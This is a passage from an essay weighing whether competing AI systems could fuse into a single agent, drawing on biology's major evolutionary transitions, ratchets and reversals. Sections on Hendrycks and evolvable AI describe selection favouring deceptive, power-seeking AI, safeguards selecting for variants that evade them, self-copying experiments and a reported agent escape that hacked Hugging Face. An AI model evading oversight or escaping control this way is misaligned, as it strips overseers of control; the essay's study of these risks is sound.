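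Companies compete and differ, but Rainey says they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. He thinks AI could change this. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were part of a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a descendant company. Markets would then select among combinations of business and AI. Schönfeldt also proposes organisations as the replicating unit in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. If organisations are the equivalent of cells, a merger would presumably resemble a corporate takeover, and competition law would strongly affect how far it went.

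States are the weakest candidate in Darwinian terms. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies as marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring. Yet states have armies and can regulate companies, so they matter most for whether a singleton forms.

A forecast can seem stronger than it is if its unit changes partway through, as when cooperation between copies of a model, acquisitions between companies and alliances between states are counted as stages of one process. A thousand copies of one company's model may cooperate perfectly while that company tries to ruin its competitors. The copies' cooperation gives no reason to think that companies or states will merge.

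### Whether natural selection acts on AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and unequal success. There are many AI systems, some are more successful than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition among companies and among countries to make people hand more and more decisions to AI. He thinks this competition will favour systems that deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

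Boudry and Friederich object that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet has produced many meek and obedient animals. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. In their view, Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce.

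They rely on a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, traits come from one or two parents, change happens in small steps and nobody guides it. AI is far from this, because engineers redesign systems in large leaps, combine features from many sources and choose what to release with some idea of the result. They call this domestication, meaning that humans control reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates.

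Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred vicious dogs and that an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They also take seriously the worry that a market could produce dangerous systems that no company intended. They answer that competition made aircraft safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators demanded it, and that nuclear power also became safer. But they concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses, and that engineers understand much less about its inner workings.

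On this last point, they reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is a good answer to the claim that selection of AI is blind. It is less reassuring about whether the selectors will get what they want, since the authors mention that breeders' crops, including potatoes, sometimes turned poisonous.

The argument about merging may not depend much on whether Hendrycks or Boudry and Friederich are right. If Hendrycks is right, selection favours selfish systems, as competition within groups does, and selfishness is the main obstacle to a major transition. Something else would have to overcome it, such as competition among groups of AI systems whose members share a fate. If Boudry and Friederich are right, AI systems will have the traits their owners select for, and a company trying to beat a competitor has little reason to select for systems that want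 to join the competitor's. It might well want systems that can strike deals with outsiders, but that takes only cooperation and doesn't require merging.

A third possibility is that very capable AI systems might plan their own development, which Boudry and Friederich think is at least as plausible as a return to blind selection. Such systems could decide to merge because they foresaw some advantage in it. Cells never did anything like that, so their history would be a poor guide to whether AI systems would merge.

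### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry, who co-founded the theory of major transitions, has applied it to AI. In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

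*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that the comparison with domestic animals isn't reassuring. Farmers select for traits that don't affect their ability to control the animal, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. The paper also warns that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

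This can happen quickly. Suppose that in each round a safeguard removes 99 per cent of ordinary self-copying programs but only 50 per cent of a rare variant, which starts as 1 program in 10,000. The variant is then 50 times as likely to survive each round. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate, there is about 1 variant for every 200 ordinary programs after one round and 1 for every 4 after two, and variants outnumber ordinary programs by about 12 to 1 after three.

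Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that AI development is still a form of breeding. One of the paper's examples of a move towards the ecosystem scenario is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests. He adds that chess programs became far better than any person without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program can act only on the board, whereas newer AI agents can operate computers.

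Commenters on his later essay raised a 2026 incident in which a system of agents running on OpenAI models broke out of its isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. It acknowledges that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". For evolution to begin, the copies would have to pass on differences that affected their survival. It's hard to say how close that is, partly because nobody has made the distinction between breeder and ecosystem measurable, as Rana and Singh complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026).

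Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". This warning is about AI as a class, which could be an ecosystem of many competitors rather than a singleton. The paper's examples include Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, parasites of parasites and arms races. Boudry expects similar arms races if AI systems ever escape human control, with attackers and defenders adapting to each other for decades, as the makers of computer viruses and antivirus software have.

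One species can also dominate others while remaining divided. Boudry and Friederich cite a figure that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals, yet humans have never had a single government. AI systems might likewise dominate people while remaining divided.

Szathmáry's warning also doesn't require AI systems to join together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguishes transitions that only change how life handles information from those that create a higher-level unit. Replacing humans with AI could be the first kind, in which case it wouldn't support the claim that competing AI systems merge.

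### People and AI as one individual

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) considers fusion between people and machines rather than between AI systems. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) gives their reasons for taking it seriously. AI already influences whom people date, which jobs they get and what education is open to them. People train AI systems, which in turn change how people behave, and as people rely on AI for memory and decisions, they may find it hard to function without it. In this partnership, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

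In a 2026 paper, Rainey is more pessimistic about who would be in charge. When two microbes formed the eukaryotic cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey says that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them.

This kind of merger still leaves many competitors. Bownds (2025), in the blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reads the paper as suggesting that competition between cultures could become faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

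The closest thing to a singleton in Rainey's work is a centralised AI that coordinates human affairs and never reproduces. He considers an extreme version in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Human evolution would then depend on that system, and selection might begin to act on people and machine together. But as long as the combination has no offspring, he places it largely outside "full Darwinian individuality".

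## How rare the transitions were and how much they depended on chance

According to Premise 1, competing units have repeatedly fused into higher-level individuals. Biologists can roughly count these events, but the totals depend heavily on which transition they count and how strictly they define it.

| Transition | Known independent origins | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eukaryotic cell | 1 | Oldest fossils about 1.65 billion years old |
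| Simple multicellularity | 25 to more than 50 | Many times, in bacteria and in eukaryotes |
| Complex multicellularity | 2 to 5, or more | Animals, fungi and algae diverged about 800 million years ago |
| Insect colonies with permanent castes | 5 among bees, wasps and ants, plus termites | Roughly the last 200 million years |

Simple multicellularity has the largest and least certain number of independent origins. *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* gives 25 or more, *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a figure of over 40, and *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* gives more than 50. But many of these cases fall well short of a higher-level individual, because a simple multicellular organism can be little more than a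 clump of similar cells.

Complex organisms, which have many cell types and a division between cells that reproduce and cells that don't, have evolved much less often. Some estimates give only two origins, animals and land plants. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, count five by adding fungi, red algae and brown algae. *Positive selection in cytochrome P450 genes is associated with gonad phenotype* lists five separate origins of large insect colonies whose queens and workers depend completely on each other: honey bees, stingless bees, two lineages of wasps and the ancestor of all ants. Termites, which descend from cockroaches, are a sixth.

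The oldest signs of life are at least 3.7 billion years old, so the eukaryotic cell took about 2 billion years to appear. About 850 million more years passed before the main complex groups diverged, and roughly another 600 million before insect colonies appeared. These shrinking gaps fit Agüera y Arcas's idea that transitions are speeding up. But far more kinds of organism existed by the end, so a first success would have come sooner even if no single lineage had become more likely to succeed. The trend also depends on which events are counted. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and colleagues look at life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans, and the gaps between those average 840 million years and differ by a factor of only two or three.

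### What the survivors leave out

Counting only living lineages can make a transition look harder than it was. A soft-bodied lineage that died out a billion years ago may have left no trace, so the eukaryotic cell may have originated more than once, even though only one origin is known.

The same method can also make a transition look easier than it was. The known origins of multicellularity are all successes, and nobody knows how many lineages began to form groups and then died out. Counting origins among close relatives can also inflate the total. The five insect origins other than the termites' all belong to one order, the Hymenoptera, many of whose solitary members already built nests and provided food for their young. Because these five had similar starting points, they should count for less than five independent origins. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on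 adaptation* describes a survey in which lineages were less likely to adapt through the same genetic processes the longer ago they had separated. AI systems share no ancestor with wasps, so repeated origins among wasps and their relatives are weak evidence about AI.

### Staying together and coming together

Fisher and colleagues asked why some multicellular lineages became individuals while others didn't. They collected data on 168 species, from every multicellular lineage except two groups of algae, and divided them by how their groups form. In 149 species, new cells stay with their parent, so the group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells that may or may not be related gather into a group. The researchers then checked whether each species must be multicellular to complete its life cycle or can live as single cells and form groups only in certain conditions, as slime moulds do.

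Of the 12 lineages with clonal groups, 9 had become obligately multicellular. Of the 5 whose cells gather, none had. If the 9 successes had fallen at random among the 17 lineages, the chance of all 5 gathering lineages missing out would be

(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.009

or about 1 in 110. Fisher and colleagues' own test, which takes account of how the species are related, gives a stronger result. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had roughly a hundred times as many cells, but with so few independent origins even that difference wasn't statistically significant. Nor did the study find a significant link between relatedness and complex multicellularity, which has arisen too rarely for a proper test.

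*Multicellularity in animals* explains why it helps for a body to start from a single cell. A mutant cell that stops cooperating may do well inside its own body, but any new body that grows from it consists entirely of cheats and does badly. If bodies form by cells gathering together instead, cheats can join cooperators and live off them again. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms this way, and its gathering cells have an average relatedness of 0.98 in the wild, yet it hasn't made the transition. If relatedness is the reason, a value slightly below 1 may be enough to prevent the transition, though five lineages are too few to be sure.

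Hughes and colleagues (2008) looked for a comparable condition in insects. They put the mating habits of living ants, bees and wasps on a family tree and worked out which habit each ancestor probably had. Eusociality, or life in colonies where some members help others to breed, arose eight times on their tree, more than the five in the table because they included simpler societies. In all eight cases, the ancestral queen mated with only one male. Queens that mate with many males, sometimes 20 or more, appeared later. The result fits the monogamy theory, which depends on workers being as closely related to their full siblings as to their own offspring.

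*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that single mating in eight out of eight cases may mean little. If most ancestral species in the order mated once, the ancestors of social species would usually have done so too, whether or not it helped sociality evolve. If 90 per cent of ancestral species mated once, eight out of eight would happen by chance 43 per cent of the time, compared with once in 256 times if only half did.

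In *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, Boomsma (2025) defends the monogamy theory against a model that assumed multiple mating, and notes that multiple mating is rare or absent in several groups of bees and wasps. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it also strengthens the objection to Hughes and colleagues, because it suggests that single mating was the normal starting point. Fisher and colleagues could compare lineages that form clonal groups with lineages that don't, so their evidence is better than that of Hughes and colleagues.

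Theoretical work adds to the evidence from the eight origins that monogamy helps eusociality evolve. In *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, Davies and Gardner (2018) reworked an analysis that had found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. When they allowed for genes with intermediate effects as well as all-or-nothing ones, they concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. In the model in *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, queens that mate two or three times can also found eusocial lineages if productivity is high enough, but at the productivity measured in one paper wasp, only queens that mate once can. So monogamy is probably very helpful but not strictly necessary.

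According to Bourke, Boomsma thinks these transitions share another condition, that the group is genetically closed. The founding partners stay committed for life, and no new genes enter afterwards.

The clonal and monogamous cases are a problem for Premise 1 because their units stayed with a parent instead of fusing with rivals. Fisher and colleagues counted five cases in which independent cells did come together, and none produced obligate individuals. The clearest mergers of independent organisms are the origin of the eukaryotic cell and the later capture of photosynthetic bacteria that became chloroplasts. Genes also joined into chromosomes, but biologists know much less about how that happened. The pattern is fairly common if "fused" includes families that stay together, but the AI argument needs rivals to have joined, and there are only a few examples of that.

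### Whether it would happen again

Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life started over, anything like human intelligence would be very unlikely to appear. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews evidence that evolution repeats itself more than this suggests. For example, different animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes.

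Most of this evidence concerns changes smaller than a major transition. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* models the step to multicellularity. In the model, a single environmental pressure could produce bodies with different types of cell, depending on the population's initial traits and the order in which mutations arrived. So evolution's largest steps may depend on luck even if many of its details are predictable.

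In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate the role of luck from when humans evolved. They appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts, since evolution and the burning of stars have little to do with each other. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that it usually takes far longer. In that case, most planets never produce observers, and on the few that do, observers tend to arrive late.

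This reasoning relies on observation selection. People can only find themselves on a planet where every step needed to produce them has happened, however improbable the steps were. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), calls a step "hard" if it was against the odds in the time allowed. Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order during a habitable period T. On planets where they all happen, the average date of step m is

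mT / (n + 1)

If T is 10 billion years, humans arrived about halfway through, which suggests one hard step. More recent estimates put T at 5 or 6 billion years, so humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through, which suggests four hard steps.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, estimates fewer hard steps by adding delays to the model. For instance, oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. When the delays total 1.5 billion years, the model fits best with two or three hard steps. Watson counts humans as one and suggests photosynthesis and probably the eukaryotic cell as the others. He rules out complex multicellularity because it evolved several times.

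Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and used dates for the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence to estimate how long each step usually takes. They first gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from about a bacterium's division time to 10 billion billion years. They then corrected for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence has evolved. In the version with life, eukaryotes and intelligence, they began with a 27 per cent probability that a planet like Earth had better than a 1 per cent chance of completing the sequence. Taking the dates into account reduced that 27 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

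That result depends on the starting assumptions, because the dates can rule out very short waits but not very long ones. If one step usually takes a trillion years and another usually takes a trillion trillion, then on the rare planets where either happens within 5 billion years, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in that time. An observer who needed the step to happen can't tell from its date which kind it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if no step could take longer than 40 billion years on average, there would be a 10 per cent probability that Earth's chance had been better than 1 in 10. They consider this cap unreasonably low. They also accept that a different rule for reasoning about observers, which favours theories that predict more observers, would overturn their conclusion.

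A second independent origin would show that a step was not astronomically rare, so they don't have this worry about multicellularity, which evolved more than once. Observation selection matters less for some transitions than for others. Humans descend from eukaryotes and animals, so both had to evolve before we could count them. We don't descend from ants or termites, so this bias doesn't affect the count of how many times insect colonies evolved.

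In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that many innovations look unique only because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. He found that supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old. He also examined recent innovations that had evolved several times, such as a tooth on the shell that some marine snails use when attacking prey. Of the groups that had these innovations and a fossil record, between 50 and 75 per cent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small could easily vanish without trace.

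Mills and colleagues give the example of the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora*, which acquired a photosynthetic bacterium between 90 and 140 million years ago, long after the separate event that led to plants. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, the acquisition of chloroplasts would look like a unique event. Still, Vermeij's dates would also make sense if the early innovations really were harder, because the basic machinery of life had to come first.

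Mills and colleagues also suggest that a first success can prevent later ones. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues this about the ability to live on light, which evolved twice using different chemistry. Once both versions had filled the available niches, a newcomer had little chance, however easily it might have evolved. This could support the expectation that the first merged AI system would keep out its competitors, although the organisms that first lived on light were not single agents and went on competing with each other.

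Mills and colleagues also propose that environmental conditions determined when humans could appear. People need more than half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Humans may have appeared late because the air wasn't suitable earlier, in which case improbable steps aren't needed to explain the timing. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

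Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres like Earth's to be very rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Astronomers can't yet check these predictions, so the merger that produced the eukaryotic cell could have been anywhere from very unlikely to nearly certain.

### One set of successes, several probabilities

People who agree on the number of successes can still disagree about how likely a transition is, because they have to choose what counts as one attempt. The table illustrates this with Fisher and colleagues' nine obligately multicellular lineages, assuming 3.7 billion years of life and, purely for illustration, 10³⁰ cell divisions a year.

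| One attempt is | Successes and attempts | Chance per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lineage that forms groups of either kind | 9 of 17 | 53 per cent |
| A lineage that forms clonal groups | 9 of 12 | 75 per cent |
| A lineage whose cells gather | 0 of 5 | About 14 per cent |
| A century of life on Earth | 9 in 37 million | About 1 in 4 million |
| A cell division | 9 in 3.7 × 10³⁹ | About 1 in 4 × 10³⁸ |

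The 14 per cent, or 1 in 7, comes from Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the five failures to avoid treating them as proof of impossibility.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A merger can look likely if we treat AI companies as lineages that already form groups, or absurd if we count in centuries. The lineage figures probably make transitions look too likely, because they leave out lineages that never formed groups. The figure for centuries is hard to apply to AI, where a lot can happen in a month. The third row is the closest match for systems that start out separate, but it rests on five cases.

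### What deliberate search changes

A defender of the AI argument can reply that evolution was slow because it searched blindly, whereas AI developers search deliberately and fast. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* links the rarity of some innovations to the number of factors they require. Developers can bring those factors together on purpose. They can also copy what worked elsewhere, return to an earlier version, or keep improving a design that at first performs too badly to have survived natural selection.

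This is a good reply to the argument from long waiting times. Nine origins in 3.7 billion years is about one every 400 million years. A search a million times faster would take about 400 years on average, and one a billion times faster would take about five months. Nobody knows how much faster the search would be for AI, so the biological dates can't show whether a merger would take a long time or happen soon. Developers still have to wait for chips and power stations, somewhat as animals had to wait for oxygen.

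Faster search does much less to resolve conflicts of interest. None of the five lineages whose cells gather into groups has become an obligate individual, despite an enormous number of generations, which suggests that they needed something other than more attempts.

In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) treats cooperation as a requirement separate from variation and fusion. Units that combine generally need a mechanism that makes them give up some of their own success for the whole. Turney claims only that transitions are possible, not probable, even when all his conditions are met.

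AI developers might find such a mechanism quickly if they looked for one, but competing companies have little reason to look.

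## When higher-level individuals break up

The argument works only if merged AI systems stay merged. If they split up as readily as they merge, any number of mergers could happen without the world ever settling into one agent. Biologists have found lineages that went from living in groups back to living alone, and others that have stayed in groups for more than 65 million years.

### Bees that went back to living alone

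Sweat bees, the family Halictidae, are the best-documented case of social species becoming solitary again. According to *Phylogeny and evolution of eusocial insects*, eusociality arose three times in this family about 20 to 25 million years ago and has frequently been lost since. In *Evolution of sociality in a primitively eusocial lineage of bees*, Danforth (2001) explains that ants and termites are less useful for studying the early stages of eusociality because they became eusocial so long ago that none of their close solitary relatives survive.

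The bee *Lasioglossum albipes* is social in some places and solitary in others. *The genetic basis of a social polymorphism in halictid bees* describes populations in western France where a female raises a brood of workers and then a brood of males and future queens. In the east, where the season is shorter and cooler, females raise only one brood, made up of males and reproductive females, and have no workers. Experiments that kept bees from different populations in the same conditions suggest that much of the difference is genetic. So natural selection can break up a society when the environment stops favouring it.

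*Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality* compares the genomes of 17 sweat bee species and finds signs that some genetic changes that help a bee in one way of life, social or solitary, harm it in the other.

Sweat bees can return to solitary living because every adult female in the social species can still reproduce. By West and colleagues' standard, their colonies never completed a major transition, so these reversals show only that unfinished transitions can be undone.

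### Single cells with multicellular ancestors

Some lineages of cyanobacteria, the bacteria that first put oxygen into the air, have also returned to single-celled life. Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015), in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, built a family tree of 65 strains from 756 proteins and worked out which ancestors were probably multicellular. In their tree, multicellularity evolved once, very early, was lost at least five times, and was regained in one or two lineages. Schirrmeister, Antonelli and Bagheri (2011), in *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, had already used a single gene and 10,000 possible trees to find at least five losses.

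*To multicellularity and back again* (Strunecký, Kozlíková‐Zapomělová and colleagues, 2026) describes two new genera of single-celled cyanobacteria. Their genomes place them within an order whose other members grow as filaments, so their ancestors probably lost multicellularity. The loss isn't quite complete, since cells of one genus occasionally form filaments two or three cells long.

Many filamentous cyanobacteria are rows of similar cells, but some have specialised cells for resting or for capturing nitrogen. In the 2015 tree, the strains that can make specialised cells form a single branch with no single-celled strains in it. We would expect this if division of labour makes it harder to return to single-celled life, although 65 strains is a small sample.

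Yeasts are single-celled fungi with multicellular ancestors. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that the yeast lifestyle evolved independently at least five times. The last common ancestor of brewer's yeast and fission yeast lived roughly 330 to 420 million years ago. It was multicellular but could already switch to living as free cells, according to *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast*. This ability probably made the change to single-celled life easier. Both kinds of yeast still form clumps or filaments in some conditions.

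It isn't clear how much of the machinery for multicellular growth yeasts have lost. *Comparative genomics reveals the origin of fungal hyphae and multicellularity* concludes that they retain the genes needed to grow hyphae, the threads that make up most fungi. But *Innovation and constraint leading to complex multicellularity in the Ascomycota* lists 1,050 genes that two multicellular groups share and yeasts either lack or have in a very different form. That study looked specifically for genes that yeasts lack, so it doesn't show how many they kept.

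### Cancers that outlive the body

Sometimes only one part breaks away. In an ordinary cancer, a line of cells stops cooperating with the body and multiplies at its expense. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* (Metzger and Goff, 2016) explains that such a cancer usually dies with its host, and that a normal immune system would reject its cells if they reached another animal.

A few cancers have overcome both obstacles. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) lists four examples, including a venereal tumour of dogs that has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years. Tasmanian devils have two, which arose independently. *A Devil of a Transmissible Cancer* (Woods, Lyons and Bettiol, 2020) traces them to Schwann cells, which insulate nerves. The cancers spread when devils bite each other, as they often do in the mating season, and have killed most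 of the devils.

These cells no longer depend on the body they came from, but they still need a body to live in, and Woods and colleagues compare them to parasites. Bourke notes similar behaviour in some social insects, whose workers may leave their own colony and produce sons in other colonies. The higher level of organisation survives in both cases. The equivalent for a merged AI system would be a component that escaped and lived off other systems, which could do a lot of damage without returning the world to its state before the merger.

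### Lineages that have never gone back

*Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* (Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues, 2007) lists five groups with no known return to solitary life: ants, termites, honeybees, stingless bees and vespid wasps. All became social at least 65 million years ago. Biologists have suggested that such lineages pass a point of no return, after which their bodies, behaviour and genes are too closely adapted to colony life for solitary living to evolve again.

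The usual explanation is the worker caste. In the most complex societies, a larva that develops as a worker has a different body from a queen and can never mate. In ants, bees and wasps, a worker may still lay unfertilised eggs, but these produce only males, so she can't found a line of her own. Bourke thinks workers may have lost their reproductive abilities in stages. For example, bumblebee workers still have the organ that stores sperm, and workers in all but a few ant species still have ovaries.

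The claim that completed transitions never reverse is partly circular. Boomsma dates a transition from the point at which helpers become irreversibly committed to helping, so a lineage whose helpers could go back hadn't made the transition. A forecaster would still need a way to recognise the commitment in advance.

Lineages can also stay social without a worker caste. Allodapine bees became social more than 40 million years ago, and nearly all their females can breed. One species, *Halterapis nigrinervis*, was thought to have lost sociality, but Chenoweth and colleagues showed that it is social too, so no living species is known to have lost it. Naked mole-rats also lack a permanent worker caste, but Bourke points out that their breeders and helpers can't produce young without each other.

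None of this shows that the rate of reversal is zero, and no number of surviving lineages could. Following one line of descent in each of Chenoweth's five groups gives at least 325 million years without a reversal. If lineages reverted at a steady rate of once every 108 million years, the chance of seeing no reversals in that time would be 5 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably lower, and counting every branch would reduce this upper limit a lot further.

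### How a ratchet works

Libby and Ratcliff, in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), propose that evolution can act like a ratchet, which turns in only one direction, when cells acquire traits that entrench them in group life. NASA's *How did multicellular life evolve* describes these traits as useful in a group but harmful to a cell living alone. In clusters of yeast, for instance, some cells die on schedule, which splits the cluster into smaller ones. This may help the remaining cells, because nutrients reach them more easily, but a yeast cell living alone gains nothing by dying.

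Early groups need something like this because living together has disadvantages. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) cite an experiment in which clustered yeast had 10 per cent lower fitness than single cells once sinking quickly was no longer an advantage. The green alga *Desmodesmus subspicatus* forms colonies when it detects a predator's chemicals, but single cells take over when the predator is absent.

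Libby and colleagues modelled a population of cells that can live alone or in groups, in an environment that alternately favours each. Suppose that when conditions favour living alone, solitary cells start with an advantage of c. While conditions favour groups, the grouped cells pick up mutations with a total benefit of s, a fifth of which carries over to the other environment. With no ratchet, the advantage of going solitary shrinks to

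c − s/5

With a ratchet, the same mutations also reduce the fitness of any cell that leaves by s, so the advantage becomes

c − 6s/5

When c is 0.1, leaving stops benefiting a cell once s reaches 0.5 without a ratchet, or about 0.083 with one. The average mutation in the model adds about 0.029 to s, so the ratchet cuts the number of average mutations needed from 17 or 18 to about 3. After that, a cell that leaves does worse even in conditions that used to favour leaving.

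Libby and colleagues also consider a ratchet that makes leaving the group rarer instead of less rewarding. For example, a mutation might delete a gene that cells need to live alone. In simulations where conditions always favoured groups, the chance that a cell switched at each division fell from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,000.

The two ratchets can reinforce each other. When the environment changed every 10 generations and each way of life had the same advantage in its own season, the population grew fastest if cells switched about 20 per cent of the time. But when the advantage of being solitary in the solitary season fell from 0.1 to 0.07, the best switching rate dropped below one in a million.

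The model makes ratchets plausible but doesn't show that they are common. Libby and colleagues say that only experiments can establish how often mutations have these effects. When they started with a gap of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the harmful-to-loners ratchet made no visible difference in the time they simulated. Some organisms would be worse off with either ratchet. To colonise new places, the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has to return to single cells, so being stuck in a group would be fatal.

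### Fusing and splitting at steady rates

A simple model shows how much the rate of splitting matters. Suppose that separate units fuse at rate a and fused units split at rate b. If f is the share that is fused, then a(1 − f) join and bf leave in each period. The share stops changing when these are equal, which happens when

f = a / (a + b)

This formula looks like the one for the traps that might prevent Wendt's world state, but b is now the rate at which unions break up, not the chance of getting stuck somewhere else.

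The 2015 cyanobacteria study estimated a rate of 0.58 for gaining multicellularity and 0.83 for losing it. At those rates, the long-run share of multicellular lineages would be 0.58/(0.58 + 0.83), or about 41 per cent. The estimates are rough, and moving each rate by one standard error gives anything from 20 to 60 per cent.

For AI, take some invented numbers that favour fusion. If separate systems have a 10 per cent chance of fusing each year, and fused ones have a 0.1 per cent chance of splitting, the long-run share is 0.1/0.101, or 99 per cent. But any particular union lasts only 1,000 years on average. Treating the rates as continuous, the chance that it is still intact after t years is

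e^(−bt)

which is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. With a constant rate of splitting, fusion is permanent only if b is exactly zero.

The best reply is that b needn't be constant, and ratchets are a reason to expect it to fall. If b starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century, the chance that the union never splits is about 87 per cent. But b has to fall fast enough. If it only halved each time the union's age doubled, a split would still be certain eventually. A defender of the argument might also say that 1,000 years is long enough to matter. That's true, but it's a weaker claim than saying the process ends permanently in a single agent.

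The model also doesn't include the number of fused units. If a thousand AI systems formed a hundred groups of ten, the fused share would be 100 per cent, but a hundred competitors would remain. So even b = 0 would establish only that mergers last, which isn't enough for Premise 4.

### Ratchets for systems with backups

A cell that leaves a group takes its mutations with it, which is why the ratchet works. Unlike a cell, an AI system can leave without its adaptations to the group, because a company that saved a copy of its model before the merger can restore that copy. In the model of Libby and colleagues, this corresponds to having no ratchet, and the merged system would have to improve six times as much before leaving was no longer an advantage.

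Deeper mixing doesn't necessarily make a merger irreversible. Suppose two models of the same design merge by averaging their numerical parameters, x and y, to give m = (x + y)/2. Nobody can recover x and y from m alone, but anyone who kept a copy of x can calculate y as 2m − x, at least until further training changes m.

Backups do go out of date. If the merged system keeps improving, a copy saved five years earlier may be too weak to compete, though this barrier to breaking up weakens if progress slows. A stronger ratchet might act on the owners. A company that relies on a shared system may lose the engineers, chips and customers it would need to run its own, and restoring a saved copy wouldn't bring them back.

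Copying also makes it easier to reassemble a merged system after it splits, so it could raise both rates. If a and b in the invented example were both 1,000 times higher, the fused share would still be 99 per cent, but the average union would last one year instead of 1,000.

The partners could try to make leaving impossible by agreeing to delete every earlier version. But each would find it hard to check that the other had done so, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged and the copy could be anywhere. A partner that suspects the other has kept a backup has good reason to keep one too.

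## Whether scale and specialisation push AI towards one system

Companies that could back out of a merger may still enter one if they expect to gain enough from it. Premise 2 is that the pressures behind fusion in biology, above all gains from scale and division of labour, also act on AI systems. Some of these gains are real, but a system that works better when it's larger can grow without joining another, so the argument depends on gains that rivals can get only by uniting.

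### When division of labour pays

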